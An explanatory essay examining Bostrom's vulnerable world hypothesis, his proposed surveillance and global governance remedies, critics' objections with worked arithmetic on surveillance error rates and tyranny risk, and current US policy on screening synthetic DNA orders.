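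A Type-0 vulnerability is a hidden risk that makes accidental devastation the default result of a discovery. In Bostrom's example "surprising strangelets", a physics experiment starts a process that converts the whole planet into a strange form of matter. Physicists have calculated that the chance of this is negligible, but they could have made a mistake. In 1954 American scientists expected a hydrogen bomb test called Castle Bravo to yield between 4 and 8 megatons. It yielded 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one of the two forms of lithium in the bomb would not contribute. The fallout poisoned islanders downwind and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. Before the first nuclear test in 1945, scientists had also calculated that it would not ignite the atmosphere. Bostrom remarks that it was lucky that, of the two calculations, this was the one they got right.

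### The remedies Bostrom rules out

Like Joy, Bostrom argues by elimination, but he derives his list of options from the hypothesis itself, whereas Joy considered only a few alternatives to relinquishment. The hypothesis applies only if technology keeps developing and the semi-anarchic condition persists, so Bostrom identifies four possible responses: restricting technology, changing people's motives, very effective preventive policing and effective global governance.

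This list omits vaccines and other defences because Bostrom's definitions already account for them. If a defence is good enough, devastation is not extremely likely, and the technology is not a black ball. The argument therefore covers only threats for which defence fails or comes too late, and nobody knows whether any exist.

Bostrom quickly dismisses a general halt to technology. He counts ideas, institutions and ways of organizing people as technology, so a halt would end nearly all invention worldwide, which he considers hardly realistic. Even if it were possible, he thinks permanent stagnation would itself be an existential catastrophe, because humanity would never achieve most of what it could have.

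But Bostrom does want people to give up particularly dangerous lines of work, as part of the differential technological development he first proposed in 2002. For example, he would discourage research on enriching uranium with lasers. A method that needed less energy or a smaller plant would make it easier for more countries to build bombs, and slightly cheaper nuclear power would hardly make up for that. He would speed up work that is mostly protective, such as monitoring disease outbreaks and detecting secret weapons programmes.

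This could help even if people will eventually invent everything that can be invented, because a vaccine is worth far more if it arrives before the germ. Bostrom also answers scientists who say that somebody else will make a dangerous discovery if they don't, an excuse that Rees had also worried about. He replies that if their work makes no difference to when the discovery comes, it wastes time and resources, and they should stop for that reason. If it brings the discovery forward by even a month, that month could matter. This is a good reply to anyone who claims to be working for the public benefit, though a scientist who wants the salary or the prize could ignore it.

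However, differential development works only if someone recognizes the dangerous work in advance and influences many competing inventors. It also gives no lasting protection where attack remains easier than defence.

He then considers changing people's motives, and estimates that halving the apocalyptic residual would reduce the risk from Type-1 technologies by only 5 or 10 percent. He explains the idea but doesn't show the calculation, which is easy to reconstruct. Suppose R people would attack if they could, and it takes N attackers to devastate civilization. Halving R helps only if the whole group is large enough to cause devastation but half of it is not, which means N must lie between R/2 and R.

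Nobody knows N in advance, because nobody knows how destructive the technology will be. Bostrom suggests treating each order of magnitude, or factor of ten, as about equally likely. On such a scale the distance between R/2 and R is always log₁₀(2), or about 0.3. If N could lie anywhere within a range of k orders of magnitude that includes both numbers, the chance that halving R prevents devastation is

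0.3 / k.

This is 10 percent if the range covers three orders of magnitude and 5 percent if it covers six.

For example, suppose N could be anything from 1 to 1,000 and R is 200. The chance of devastation is then 77 percent, and halving R to 100 lowers it to 67 percent. Halving the chance of devastation would mean reducing the 200 would-be attackers to about 14. (The 5 and 10 percent are percentage points, and ten points in this example are about an eighth of the original risk.) The result depends on Bostrom's guess about how N is spread, but it suggests that measures such as Rees's proposal to narrow the gap between rich and poor would give little protection, whatever their other benefits.

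Changing motives is more promising when only a few people need to change. Bostrom points out that "safe first strike" would be much less alarming if the two rivals were as friendly as Finland and Sweden. If a new technology can at first be used only in certain laboratories, screening job applicants there could delay its misuse by a few years.

He also considers more familiar precautions. Secrecy fails because other people can make the same discovery, and he thinks scientists have a poor record of censoring themselves. Restricting access to materials works well against some dangers, but not those whose ingredients are already everywhere. Deterrence does not work on the apocalyptic residual, even if every attacker is certain to be caught. One group's caution achieves little if careless groups soon get the same technology, and assessing a risk reduces it only if somebody acts on the assessment.

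Bostrom rejects each of these measures only as a general solution. This standard is demanding, because a measure that protected the world from nine black balls out of ten would fail it.

### Policing for individuals and governance for states

In his comparison with drug laws and tax laws, Rees treated hidden individuals and unwilling governments as one problem. Bostrom separates them, and thinks the world has one gap in its control of individuals and another in its control of states.

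Preventive policing is meant to stop individuals and small groups. If somebody discovered an easy way to destroy a city, a state would have to notice and stop anyone who began preparing to do it, including people who did not care about punishment. Such policing would do little about "safe first strike", where the attacker is a state. It might make matters worse, because the bloodiest wars in history depended on governments that were very good at collecting taxes, conscripting soldiers and spreading propaganda.

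Global governance is meant to restrain states. Bostrom thinks an institution that could enforce its decisions would trivially solve the "safe first strike" scenario. It would order every state to dismantle its nuclear weapons and send inspectors with whatever powers they needed to prevent rebuilding. It might keep some weapons of its own in case a state tried to rebuild. It could also make every state do its share to limit emissions in the "worse global warming" scenario. That would seldom require intensive surveillance, because dangerous emissions build up slowly, governments can penalize polluters afterwards, and it does not matter much if a few escape punishment.

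Some dangers would require both surveillance of individuals and governance of states. If one person could start a pandemic that killed billions, every state would have to watch its people closely enough to prevent it. A country might refuse, perhaps because its constitution protected privacy. Bostrom compares such a country to a failed state that shelters pirates and terrorists. Other countries "certainly would have ground for complaint", he writes, and a strong enough global institution could make it comply. This is the most coercive part of his argument, because voters in such a country could not choose to accept the risk for themselves.

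He claims that the two capacities together would protect civilization from most vulnerabilities, though neither would do much about "surprising strangelets", or Type-0 disasters. He defines these as disasters that even well-coordinated authorities would have allowed because they thought the experiment was worth doing.

Bostrom wants this protection so that science and technology can safely continue, whereas Joy wanted inspectors to enforce limits on what people could develop or even try to find out. A biologist who might have to give up a whole line of work under Joy's treaty could probably continue it under Bostrom's scheme, though she would have to wear a camera.

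### The High-tech Panopticon and its price

Bostrom imagines a surveillance system he calls the "High-tech Panopticon", after Jeremy Bentham's eighteenth-century design for a prison in which one guard could watch every inmate. Everybody wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with microphones and with cameras pointing in several directions. The tag continuously uploads encrypted video and sound, and AI classifies the wearer's hand movements and nearby objects. If something looks suspicious, the system sends the live feed to a "patriot monitoring station", where a "freedom officer" watches and listens. The officer can speak to the wearer, ask for a better view, or send an inspector, a police unit or a drone. People may take the tag off only in places with enough other sensors, which include most buildings and vehicles. Software blurs intimate body parts and can hide names and faces until an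 investigation needs them, and both people and AI monitor the officers.

Bostrom chose the names to sound Orwellian. He explains in a note that he wanted to remind readers of the full range of uses such a system could have. Early readers still worried that the scene was too memorable, and one of them suggested making it a bit more boring in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis Nick Bostrom's new paper*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum. Years later, Bostrom complained to Spencer Greenberg, the host of the podcast Clearer Thinking, that people accused him of advocating the tag. Another podcast, The Cognitive Revolution, republished the interview as *The Path to Utopia, with Nick Bostrom*.

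Bostrom writes that monitoring everyone in the world would take less than 1 percent of world GDP if the system cost about $140 per person per year. The world had about 7.7 billion people in 2019, so the system would have cost about $1.08 trillion a year. That was 1.2 percent of world GDP at market exchange rates (about $88 trillion), slightly more than he says. But a dollar buys more in poor countries than in rich ones. Adjusted for purchasing power, world GDP was about $135 trillion, and the system would have cost 0.8 percent of it.

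The claim has become easier to defend since then. In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, Bostrom (2025) puts the American share of world GDP at 26 percent at market rates and 15 percent after adjusting for purchasing power. American GDP is about $30 trillion, so world GDP is about $115 trillion by the first measure and $200 trillion by the second. Monitoring 8.2 billion people would therefore cost 1.0 percent of world GDP at market rates and 0.6 percent after the adjustment. Market rates fit cameras and chips better, since these cost much the same everywhere, while the adjusted measure fits the wages of the officers watching the screens.

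So the arithmetic is about right, but the $140 is only an assumption about how far prices might fall. The burden would also be less equal than a world average suggests. In a country with an annual GDP of $1,000 per person, $140 is 14 percent of GDP, and somebody else would probably have to pay. Bostrom thinks the system might still save money overall, because it would nearly eliminate many crimes and reduce spending on police, courts and prisons.

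Bostrom sees two ways the public might come to accept near-total surveillance. People could drift into it because each step was convenient, much as Rees expected, or a disaster could frighten governments into a crash programme. He thinks that after a few great cities had been destroyed, there would probably be strong support for locking up a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. He suggests that making only the people on a list of suspects wear tags might be milder than that.

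### Building the system before anyone needs it

Bostrom doubts that there would be time to build any of this after a black ball appeared. He imagines a leading biology laboratory publishing an article and a blogger, the following week, posting a clever way for anybody to use the result for mass destruction. The authorities might have hours or days to respond, but a reliable system of universal surveillance would take many years to build.

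International agreements are slow too, even when everybody accepts the danger. During the Cold War, both superpowers knew that nuclear war could destroy them. They could have greatly reduced the risk by giving up most of their weapons, which would also have saved more than ten trillion dollars. After decades of effort they had achieved only limited disarmament. Bostrom calls the hope that a worse danger would have made them try harder "rather shaky ground on which to rest the fate of civilization", since a worse technology might also give states stronger reasons to cheat or to stay out of an agreement.

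Bostrom suggests that states could develop the capacity for intrusive surveillance before they need it and leave most of it switched off. He admits that even an idle system might make oppression more likely, and proposes designing it so that several independent parties must consent before anyone can use it.

The argument about timing is sound if a black ball would come without warning. But people would have to pay for the system, and take the political risks, before seeing the evidence that would normally justify it. Joy could at least point to technologies he thought were on the way. Bostrom's case for acting early is strongest for dangers that nobody has identified yet, but it is also hardest to judge how much protection against those dangers is justified.

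### A reason without a verdict

Bostrom describes his conclusion as a "pro tanto reason" to strengthen surveillance, preventive policing and global governance, meaning a reason that others may outweigh. He says its strength is roughly proportional to the probability that the hypothesis is true. He doesn't estimate that probability, and says that showing the hypothesis to be true is not a main purpose of the article.

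Bostrom lists some of the harms that surveillance and a world government could do, as well as benefits such as less crime and fewer wars, and declines to say which outweigh the other. He adds that he says little about the objections because they are already well known, and that this does not mean he thinks they are weak.

The reason is also narrow. For individuals, it supports a capacity to stop acts that nearly everyone condemns, which would not include most police work. For states, it supports a capacity to settle disputes that could otherwise devastate civilization, which need not extend to trade or fishing. But it does not require legitimate methods. Bostrom writes that, as far as the hypothesis is concerned, it would theoretically be enough if one superpower became so dominant that it could impose a solution on everyone else in an emergency.

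Bostrom writes in the article's summary that civilization would need "ubiquitous real-time worldwide surveillance" to have a general capacity to deal with inventions that let individuals kill on a huge scale. If the qualification about a general capacity is left out, this looks like a demand. His practical advice is much more modest. He suggests that anyone who wants to start work might prudently begin with the fields where black balls seem most likely, above all biotechnology. The measures he suggests include tracking important materials and equipment, checking the backgrounds of people in certain laboratories, making suppliers find out who their customers are, protecting whistleblowers and strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention. He also wants funders and ethics committees to ask whether a project would make things easier for terrorists. Joy would have found much of this familiar.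 Bostrom warns that such measures cover only some of the possible dangers, perhaps only for a time, and that fundamental changes in policing and global governance may be the only way to be safe in general.

### Bostrom's later statements

When Greenberg asked about universal monitoring in the interview that The Cognitive Revolution republished, Bostrom said his gut sympathies were with the punks who defy the state bureaucracy. On reflection, he did not know what would make the future go best, and he placed himself "more on the agnostic end". He thought AI could already analyse what everybody says and writes, whereas security services used to need a human analyst for each person of interest. A government could use such analysis to punish people for their opinions. But he also imagined something like a large village, where a swindler could not cheat one person and move on to the next because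 everyone would know.

Greenberg also asked how likely a black ball was, and Bostrom gave no number. His best guesses about where one might come from were an AI tool for designing biological weapons and AI applications that disturb social life, including surveillance and automated propaganda. Surveillance, his main protection against dangerous individuals in 2019, was now also among the possible dangers he named. In Gulan Media's *Professor Nick Bostrom to Gulan* (2026), he said that AI and biotechnology were "still at least a little bit off" from making civilization vulnerable to destruction.

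Bostrom also made a much less ambitious proposal for governing relations between states, in a 2025 paper on who should develop artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work). He tentatively preferred companies with shareholders all over the world, operating under government rules, to a nationalized project or one run by something like the United Nations. Rival powers that owned shares would profit from each other's success and might have less reason to race. He thought a new international body could take too long to set up, and that already powerful states might not accept it. In a preamble for the website LessWrong, he called the model "basically the status quo" and said he was not putting it forward with a very high level of conviction. He intended it for the period before AI greatly surpasses human beings, so it does not retract what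 he wrote about global governance in 2019. But shared ownership would restrain a government far less than an institution that could force it to disarm.

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, considers whether people should delay AI that far exceeds human abilities. He counts only the interests of people now alive and says that the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. In his simplest model, people have an average of 40 years left to live, and successful superintelligence would cure ageing and raise this to 1,400 years. Launching it would increase their life expectancy unless the chance that it killed everyone was above 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97 percent. When he lets safety improve with time, waiting is often worthwhile, but usually for no more than a few years. The results depend heavily on the 1,400-year figure and leave out future generations, whose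 interests would favour more patience. Bostrom gives great weight to what people lose by forgoing a technology, as he did when he objected to general relinquishment.

Bostrom's 2026 paper lists many ways a pause in AI development could backfire. One is that states would create a strong apparatus to enforce it and the future would become more totalitarian. He writes that an international ban might have this effect, or might become permanent. Without tight enforcement, though, the work would continue in secret or in the least cooperative countries. A ban by a single government could push development into the military. He finds a pause relatively attractive if the leading developer pauses alone, using some of its lead over competitors to take extra precautions. This would require no enforcement regime, and the pause would end by itself when a competitor caught up. It might be short, since the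 leader is only a few months ahead.

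## Whether surveillance and world governance would reduce the danger

Bostrom left it to others to weigh the protection that surveillance and world government might give against the harm they might do. Some critics fear surveillance and world government themselves. Others doubt that the monitoring would work well enough, that black balls exist, or that watching everybody is the best way to prepare for one.

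### A tyranny that nobody could overthrow

Most tyrannies end because the ruler dies, the army changes sides or a neighbour invades. A government able to stop any small group from preparing an attack could also stop one from preparing a revolt, and a world government would have no neighbours to invade it. Bostrom acknowledges this risk, writing that if a pernicious ideology or a special interest captured a world government, it might never allow the experiments that could reveal a better way to live. He adds that people who think everything they say is on record may become guarded and bland, and that those with unpopular beliefs would have nowhere to hide.

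Suppose a world government has a 1 in 200 chance each year of becoming a tyranny. If tyrannies last 20 years on average, the world will spend about 9 percent of its time under one. If surveillance makes them permanent, the world has a 39 percent chance of being under one within a century, and the chance keeps rising after that.

Bostrom's main safeguard is what he calls "structured transparency". Several independent parties would have to consent before the system could run, and officials would see only the information they legitimately needed, with names and faces removed where possible. An inspector might learn what was growing in someone's fermenter without hearing the owner's private conversations. Bostrom hopes that cryptography could enforce such limits, though he claims only that the result might be "somewhat resistant" to misuse. Cryptography can stop an official who lacks the other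 parties' keys, but it cannot keep those parties independent of a ruler who appoints them all. Bostrom admits in a note that even an uncorrupted system might inspire copies that lack its democratic safeguards.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda on AI policy, suggests using AI systems as monitors and wiping their memories, which would leave no archive for a blackmailer or a later regime to search. But whoever writes the monitors' instructions could still have them look for dissidents.

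Bostrom's more interesting reply is that the alternative to a careful surveillance project begun in a calm period may be a much worse system built by frightened governments after a disaster, rather than no surveillance at all. The careful project could reduce the risk of tyranny by making the worse system unnecessary. This is a good argument if surveillance on that scale is coming anyway, but it assumes that safeguards designed in calm times survive a crisis.

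American history is not very encouraging about legal limits on surveillance. In 1978, after scandals over domestic spying, Congress set up a special court to approve wiretaps of suspected foreign agents in the United States. In October 2001, a few weeks after the September 11 attacks, President George W. Bush secretly authorized the National Security Agency to intercept some Americans' international communications without going to the court. The public found out in December 2005. The 1978 law did help, because it gave critics grounds for calling the programme illegal, but only after four years and in a country with a free press.

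Surveillance might also create some of the enemies it is supposed to catch. In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, the astronomer Milan Ćirković points out that membership of the apocalyptic residual can change, and proposes that totalitarian rule drives people into it. He names the effect after a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, an astrophysicist who sees Red Guards beat her father to death and later invites aliens to invade the Earth. Gradually expanding surveillance could enlarge the residual, and this growth would then seem to justify more surveillance.

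A novel is weak evidence, but Bostrom offers no evidence that the residual would stay the same size. By his own reasoning, though, a change in its size would have a limited effect. If halving the residual lowers the risk from Type-1 technologies by only 5 or 10 percent, doubling it should raise the risk by about as much. Surveillance would easily make up for that increase if it worked well, but might not if it worked badly.

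### Eight thousand plotters among eight billion people

To see how accurate surveillance would have to be, suppose that one person in a million would destroy civilization given the means, which is the low end of what Bostrom finds plausible, and that a machine flags 99 percent of these people and 0.1 percent of everyone else. Human officers then review each flagged case. They correctly identify 99 percent of the dangerous people and continue to suspect 1 percent of the innocent.

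| | Would-be destroyers | Innocent people |
|---|---|---|
| World population | 8,000 | about 8 billion |
| Machine flags | 7,920 | about 8 million |
| Officers still suspect | 7,841 | about 80,000 |

The machine alone flags about a thousand innocent people for each real plotter and misses 80 plotters. Bostrom thinks that after losing a few great cities, the public might agree to imprison anyone with more than a 1 percent chance of attempting such an attack, even if that meant locking up a hundred innocent people for each plotter. A person this machine flags has only about a 0.1 percent chance. To get down to a hundred to one, the machine could wrongly flag no more than about one innocent person in 10,000. Even then, governments that jailed everyone it flagged would imprison some 800,000 innocent people, in a world that now has more than 11 million prisoners.

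Detection would probably be harder in practice. The 8,000 would not all begin preparing in the same year, and if only 80 did, the machine would flag about 100,000 innocent people for each plotter it caught. A machine that watches continuously could also make new errors every day. If its daily error rate were 0.1 percent, it would flag each of us about once every three years.

In Bostrom's defence, a flag in the High-tech Panopticon would not automatically send anyone to prison. An officer first looks at the video and may just ask the wearer what he is doing. At ten minutes a case, about 170,000 officers working eight-hour shifts could deal with 8 million flags a day, which is a small workforce for the whole world. Most false alarms would cause only a few minutes' delay and some embarrassment.

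The officers' review also brings the ratio down to about ten innocent people per plotter, well below a hundred. But the officers let 79 real plotters go, which roughly doubles the number at large to 159. If the machine flagged 8 million new people every day, the officers would leave 29 million innocent people under suspicion over a year.

These sums are correct only if the officers' mistakes are independent of the machine's. They may not be, since both judge the same video, and an innocent scene, such as a man mixing chemicals for home-made fireworks, could look suspicious to both. Bostrom suggests in a note that the system could show each anonymized video to a hundred random citizens and pass the case to the authorities if at least ten of them found it suspicious. If each citizen has a 5 percent chance of finding an innocent scene suspicious, the panels will forward about 3 percent of the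 false alarms. If the chance is 10 percent, they will forward 55 percent. So a small increase in public nervousness, as one would expect after an attack, could overwhelm the authorities with false alarms.

The harm that 80 or 159 uncaught plotters could do depends on the weapon. If each destroyed one city, the result would be the worst disaster in history, but the deaths would probably stay below Bostrom's threshold of 15 percent of the world's population. If one person could release a germ that killed billions, the system would have to catch every plotter. For a 90 percent chance of catching all 8,000, the chance of missing each plotter could be no more than about 1 in 76,000. Surveillance is therefore least dependable against the deadliest weapons, which are also the strongest reason for adopting it.

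False alarms do less harm when they lead to milder measures. Bostrom mentions that governments could bar people they only weakly suspect from the equipment and materials needed for an attack. An innocent person might then lose a hobby or a job, which is much better than going to prison. A society that accepted this could set its surveillance systems to flag more people and so miss fewer plotters. But these restrictions would work only against weapons that require unusual equipment or materials, and would be useless against a bomb made of glass and a battery.

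### Governments as the source of the danger

Governments have built nearly all the weapons that could devastate civilization. In 1986 the two superpowers had about 70,000 nuclear warheads between them, and no terrorist group has had anything comparable to the Soviet germ weapons programme. Surveillance of citizens does nothing to restrain the government that carries it out, and may make it easier for that government to keep such a programme secret. Vladimir Pasechnik could expose Biopreparat, part of the Soviet programme, because he hid his intentions until he was abroad. He would have had little chance of hiding them if the state had made him wear a camera around his neck.

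Better surveillance could help states check whether others were keeping arms treaties, but Bostrom finds it equally plausible that it would worsen conflict between them, unless they also had a reliable way to settle their disputes. He also observes that states' ability to monitor their own citizens is growing much faster than global governance. The world may therefore have more powerful governments for some time without a stronger authority over them, which by his own reasoning could be more dangerous than what we have now. Someone who accepted his whole argument might want stronger global institutions before better surveillance.

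Establishing surveillance and world governance could be dangerous too. If one superpower were about to become strong enough to impose its will on everyone, its rivals would have a reason to attack while they still could, much as in Bostrom's "safe first strike" scenario. Negotiation avoids this problem, but it might take decades.

In *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, Maxwell Tabarrok argues that a world state would probably increase the danger overall. To keep power, it would want nuclear weapons and an AI that watched everybody, which he considers the two most dangerous technologies of our time. It would search for more black balls to stay ahead of its subjects, and suppress any invention that might shift power to someone else. When a commenter objected that Bostrom had claimed only a pro tanto reason for surveillance, Tabarrok admitted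 being careless in places but still thought the narrower claim was wrong.

Tabarrok argues convincingly that a government with the power to solve a problem may not use it. Most governments subsidize fossil fuels despite the harm, though nothing prevents them from stopping. He is less convincing about the search for new weapons. Fear of rivals has driven most arms races, and a ruler without foreign enemies could control a crowd with weapons much less destructive than a hydrogen bomb. Bostrom describes a different danger in a note. If an AI police force could suppress any revolt and robots could do the work, a ruler would no longer need most of the population, and the usual practical reasons against mass murder would weaken. He adds that such a ruler would often have less to gain from killing people, since the police would keep the ruler safe and there would be plenty of wealth for everyone.

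### Whether the world is becoming more vulnerable

In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a blog post about a draft of Bostrom's article, the economist Robin Hanson (2018) doubted that individuals were becoming more dangerous. He had yet to see a data series that showed such a trend for guns, bombs, poison, germs, planes or hacking, though many people in the technology industry said there was one. He quoted the writer Kevin Kelly, who claimed in 2012 that a person working alone could kill no more people than someone could have killed 2,000 years ago. He also quoted Anders Sandberg, whom Bostrom thanks in the article, who had looked for a strong trend in the damage small groups can do and had not found one. By the index Sandberg used, AK-47 rifles and nuclear weapons were about equally lethal per dollar.

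This is a good reason to doubt that the danger is rising steadily, but it is much weaker evidence about the danger from a sudden discovery. The physicist Michael Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, imagines a planet with an atmosphere of carbon dioxide and deserts of magnesium grains, each with a thin protective coating. Carbon dioxide smothers ordinary flames, so nobody there has ever seen a fire. But magnesium burns hot enough to break carbon dioxide down and release more oxygen. Once someone learned enough chemistry to make a little oxygen and an intense spark, they could set the deserts alight. Nielsen has done only basic checks on the chemistry, but on such a planet a chart of past deaths by fire would give no warning of the disaster.

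Hanson's other objection is that "bad cases make bad law". Lawyers warn against changing the law to suit an extreme case, and he thinks the same may be true of planning for unlikely catastrophes, because equally extreme scenarios count against strong government. Bostrom had looked for new benefits of governance, and Hanson wanted someone to look just as hard for new drawbacks. (He is no enemy of governance, and would make it a priority to get better at it.)

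The difficulty is easy to see in symbols. Let p be the probability that the vulnerable world hypothesis is true, and d the chance that surveillance and world government would then prevent devastation. Let t be the chance that they would lead to a permanent tyranny, and b how bad that would be compared with devastation. Leaving aside all other effects, they are worth having only if

p × d > t × b.

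If p is 10 percent, d is 50 percent and permanent tyranny would be twice as bad as devastation, the chance of tyranny must stay below 2.5 percent. Nobody knows any of these numbers even roughly. The right-hand side omits p because people would face the risk of tyranny whether or not the hypothesis was true.

### Looking into the urn before drawing

The urn metaphor suggests that inventors draw blindly and that each ball keeps its colour. Tabarrok objects that one ball can change another's colour, since a good enough vaccine makes a germ much less dangerous. He argues that if every black ball has an antidote in the urn, people should draw fast, and draw many balls at once so that a danger and its antidote may come out together.

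Drawing more balls at once helps only a little. In an urn of 100 balls with one black ball and one antidote, drawing one at a time gives a 50 percent chance of getting the black ball before the antidote. Drawing ten at a time lowers this to 45 percent. Inventing faster may help more. If a dangerous invention brings a 5 percent chance of disaster each year and the antidote takes ten years, the total risk is 40 percent, and halving the wait cuts it to 23 percent. But factories, clinical trials and legislatures would have to speed up as well. The argument also depends on every black ball having an antidote. Tabarrok thinks this is almost certain because useful inventions far outnumber dangerous ones, but a million useful inventions may include nothing that helps against a particular poison.

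Ćirković would rather people study the urn first. A broken car looks complicated to its owner, he says, but a mechanic has a mental map of what each part does and which parts tend to fail. He proposes a similar map of technology, a "tech tree" like those in strategy games, which would show what each invention leads to and which branches are dangerous. Researchers could build it from expert surveys, patent records and computer models. He offers this as an addition to Bostrom's proposals, and accepts that in an unlucky world something like the Panopticon might be necessary. Bostrom had already suggested that the balls might have textures that give clues to their colour, but he barely developed the idea.

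Mirror life is good evidence for Ćirković, because biologists recognized the danger at least a decade before anyone could make such an organism. Fission is evidence against him, since Szilard was looking for a chain reaction from 1933 and still had the wrong mechanism in mind in 1935. Dangers further in the future are harder to map. Tabarrok remarks that if nuclear war ever kills billions, quantum mechanics will have been a black ball, which nobody could have predicted while physicists were developing the theory.

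Publishing a good map would also be dangerous. Nielsen compares some technologies to demons that people summon by saying their names, and suspects that early warnings about AI inspired several power-seeking people to found what became the leading AI companies. The apocalyptic residual could also read the map. Somebody would still have to keep researchers off the dangerous branches, a step Ćirković mostly leaves aside. Even so, watching a few kinds of laboratory is much less intrusive than watching everybody.

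### Defences that work without identifying anyone

An air filter removes germs from a room no matter who put them there, so it works without surveillance. Joy thought that defences would come too late. But Bostrom's case for surveillance depends on how probable his vulnerable world hypothesis is, and every defence that works makes the hypothesis less probable and surveillance less necessary.

The best-known advocate of this approach is Vitalik Buterin (2025), a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, whose *d/acc* stands for "decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration". He wants people to speed up technologies that help them defend themselves more than those that help them do harm. Bostrom had recommended much the same in 2002, but Buterin adds a distrust of central power. In a 2023 essay quoted by Unchained, he complained about plans to save the world by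 giving a few people "extreme and opaque power". Wiblin and Harris (2024), in *Vitalik Buterin on defensive acceleration and how to regulate AI*, list some of the technologies he has in mind, such as better fortifications, satellite internet that is hard to knock out, and new ways of making vaccines.

Defence looks most promising against the germs that worried Joy, Rees and Bostrom. If each person with a disease infects three others, an outbreak will die away once filters, ventilation and masks prevent 70 percent of infections, because each case then leads to only 0.9 new ones. These measures work even against a new airborne germ. A disease as contagious as measles is much harder to stop, because one case can infect about 15 people and the defences would have to prevent more than 93 percent of infections. Clean indoor air also would not protect crops from a mirror bacterium in the soil.

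There is little defence against a bomb that is easy to make. Tabarrok suggests blast-resistant buildings and a dispersed population, but people in Bostrom's scenario abandon the cities anyway, which is part of what makes it so grim. Neither measure would help against an accident that turned the planet into strange matter, because it would kill everyone.

Between rival states, the effect could increase or reduce the danger. Missile submarines made the Cold War safer, but a very good missile shield might make war more likely, because a government that had one could attack with less fear of retaliation, and its rivals would know that.

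Defensive inventions could also help when millions of people each do a little harm. Bostrom guesses that a saving of less than 1 percent of income might tempt half the world's population to do something collectively ruinous. A cheaper harmless alternative, such as clean energy in his "worse global warming" scenario, would remove that temptation without any inspectors, whereas moral appeals would have to overcome it in billions of people.

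Nielsen points out that markets supply too little safety, because much of the benefit goes to people who have not paid for it. For example, a shop that installs air filters also protects everyone its customers would otherwise have infected. He suggests taxing technologies that harm third parties, perhaps including an "AI danger tax", and creating new financial instruments to fund protection.

Nielsen does not reject surveillance altogether. He asks whether anyone could design what he calls "provably beneficial surveillance", with very strong guarantees that it would suppress catastrophic risks and leave people at least as free as they are today. He admits that he has not worked out how to design it. He is encouraged that Apple knows far more about him than the Stasi, the East German secret police, knew about most citizens, yet seems to have done much less harm. The comparison is less reassuring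 than he suggests, because Apple has competitors and courts can overrule it, while surveillance is, by his own account, naturally a monopoly.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* is pessimistic about relying on defence, because it would have to work against every kind of weapon of mass destruction. If there were ten kinds and each defence independently had a 95 percent chance of working, the chance that all ten worked would be only about 60 percent. There may also be weapons that no defence could stop, which Nielsen (2024), in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, calls "dominant recipes for ruin". A cheap way of making a large black hole on the Earth's surface would be one, though he thinks it implausible and worries more about some easily made form of grey goo. The only protection he sees against such recipes is to suppress the branches of science that lead to them,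 as Joy wanted in 2000.

Buterin also wants more than defence. He opposed pausing AI in 2024, but in his 2025 post he wanted governments to be able to impose a global "soft pause" on industrial-scale computing hardware if milder measures, such as legal liability for harm, were not enough. The pause would be compulsory worldwide, but it would apply to companies that make and run large numbers of specialized chips and would not require individuals to wear cameras.

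## What governments control now: DNA synthesis and advanced AI models

Governments already control synthetic DNA and the most capable AI models by placing requirements on suppliers, much as Buterin's pause would control computing hardware. Joy, Rees and Bostrom all worried about both fields.

### How a company screens an order for DNA

A biologist who needs a gene can send its sequence to a company and receive the DNA by post. Joy was right that an idea does not need to be mined or refined, but a virus's genetic sequence cannot infect anyone until someone makes the virus, and the companies that sell DNA can refuse orders.

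A company that screens its DNA orders checks both the sequence and the customer, as Epstein, Williams and Sharkey (2026) explain in *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*. Software compares the order with databases of genes from dangerous organisms. If it finds a match, an expert decides whether to accept the order, ask more questions or refuse. The company also confirms the customer's identity, checks the name against official lists of barred buyers, and asks anyone who wants a worrying sequence to show a legitimate use for it. It keeps records for years and reports suspicious orders to the authorities.

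DNA synthesis companies began regulating themselves by choice. In 2002 scientists at Stony Brook, New York, announced that they had made live poliovirus from synthetic DNA. In 2006 a *Guardian* reporter invented a company, ordered a short piece of the smallpox genome and had it delivered to a house in London. By then the US Congress had made it a crime to make smallpox without permission, punishable by 25 years to life in prison. The law defined the virus so loosely that it arguably covered the strain used in the vaccine, and companies feared that an ordinary order could make them accomplices. They began agreeing on shared rules, partly so that any later government rules would be sensible.

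Five companies founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium in 2009. It now has 36 members with about 80 percent of the world market, according to *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids*. That is a considerable success for self-regulation, but the price of DNA keeps falling while the experts who review flagged orders remain expensive. In 2009 two large manufacturers proposed replacing the experts with an automatic check against a list, which would have been cheaper but less thorough. They withdrew the plan within months after criticism. A company outside the consortium can save even more by not screening orders at all.

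### From guidance to a condition of funding

The American government published voluntary guidance on screening in 2010 and broadened it in 2023. In 2006, the advisory board that later reviewed the bird flu papers had already suggested a stronger measure, requiring federally funded researchers to buy only from companies that screened. The government adopted this idea in its 2024 framework, but accepted companies' own statements that they complied.

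The requirement was due to start on 26 April 2025, but by then President Trump had revoked the executive order behind it. On 5 May he signed another, on the safety of biological research, which gave officials 90 days to revise or replace the framework. He wanted screening to be "comprehensive, scalable, and verifiable", as quoted in a Rutgers University notice, *Federal Framework for Screening the Synthesis of Nucleic Acids*. The order was also meant to cover privately funded work, which makes up an estimated 25 percent of American research on human pathogens, according to *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs*.

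The replacement took 18 months. Under the policy of 5 November 2026, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, will test the screening systems instead of relying on suppliers' assurances. Suppliers must submit every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the units of DNA) to a screener that NIST has verified. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes the penalties, which fall mainly on buyers. Researchers who break the rules can lose their funding immediately and be ineligible for new funding for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against the whole university.

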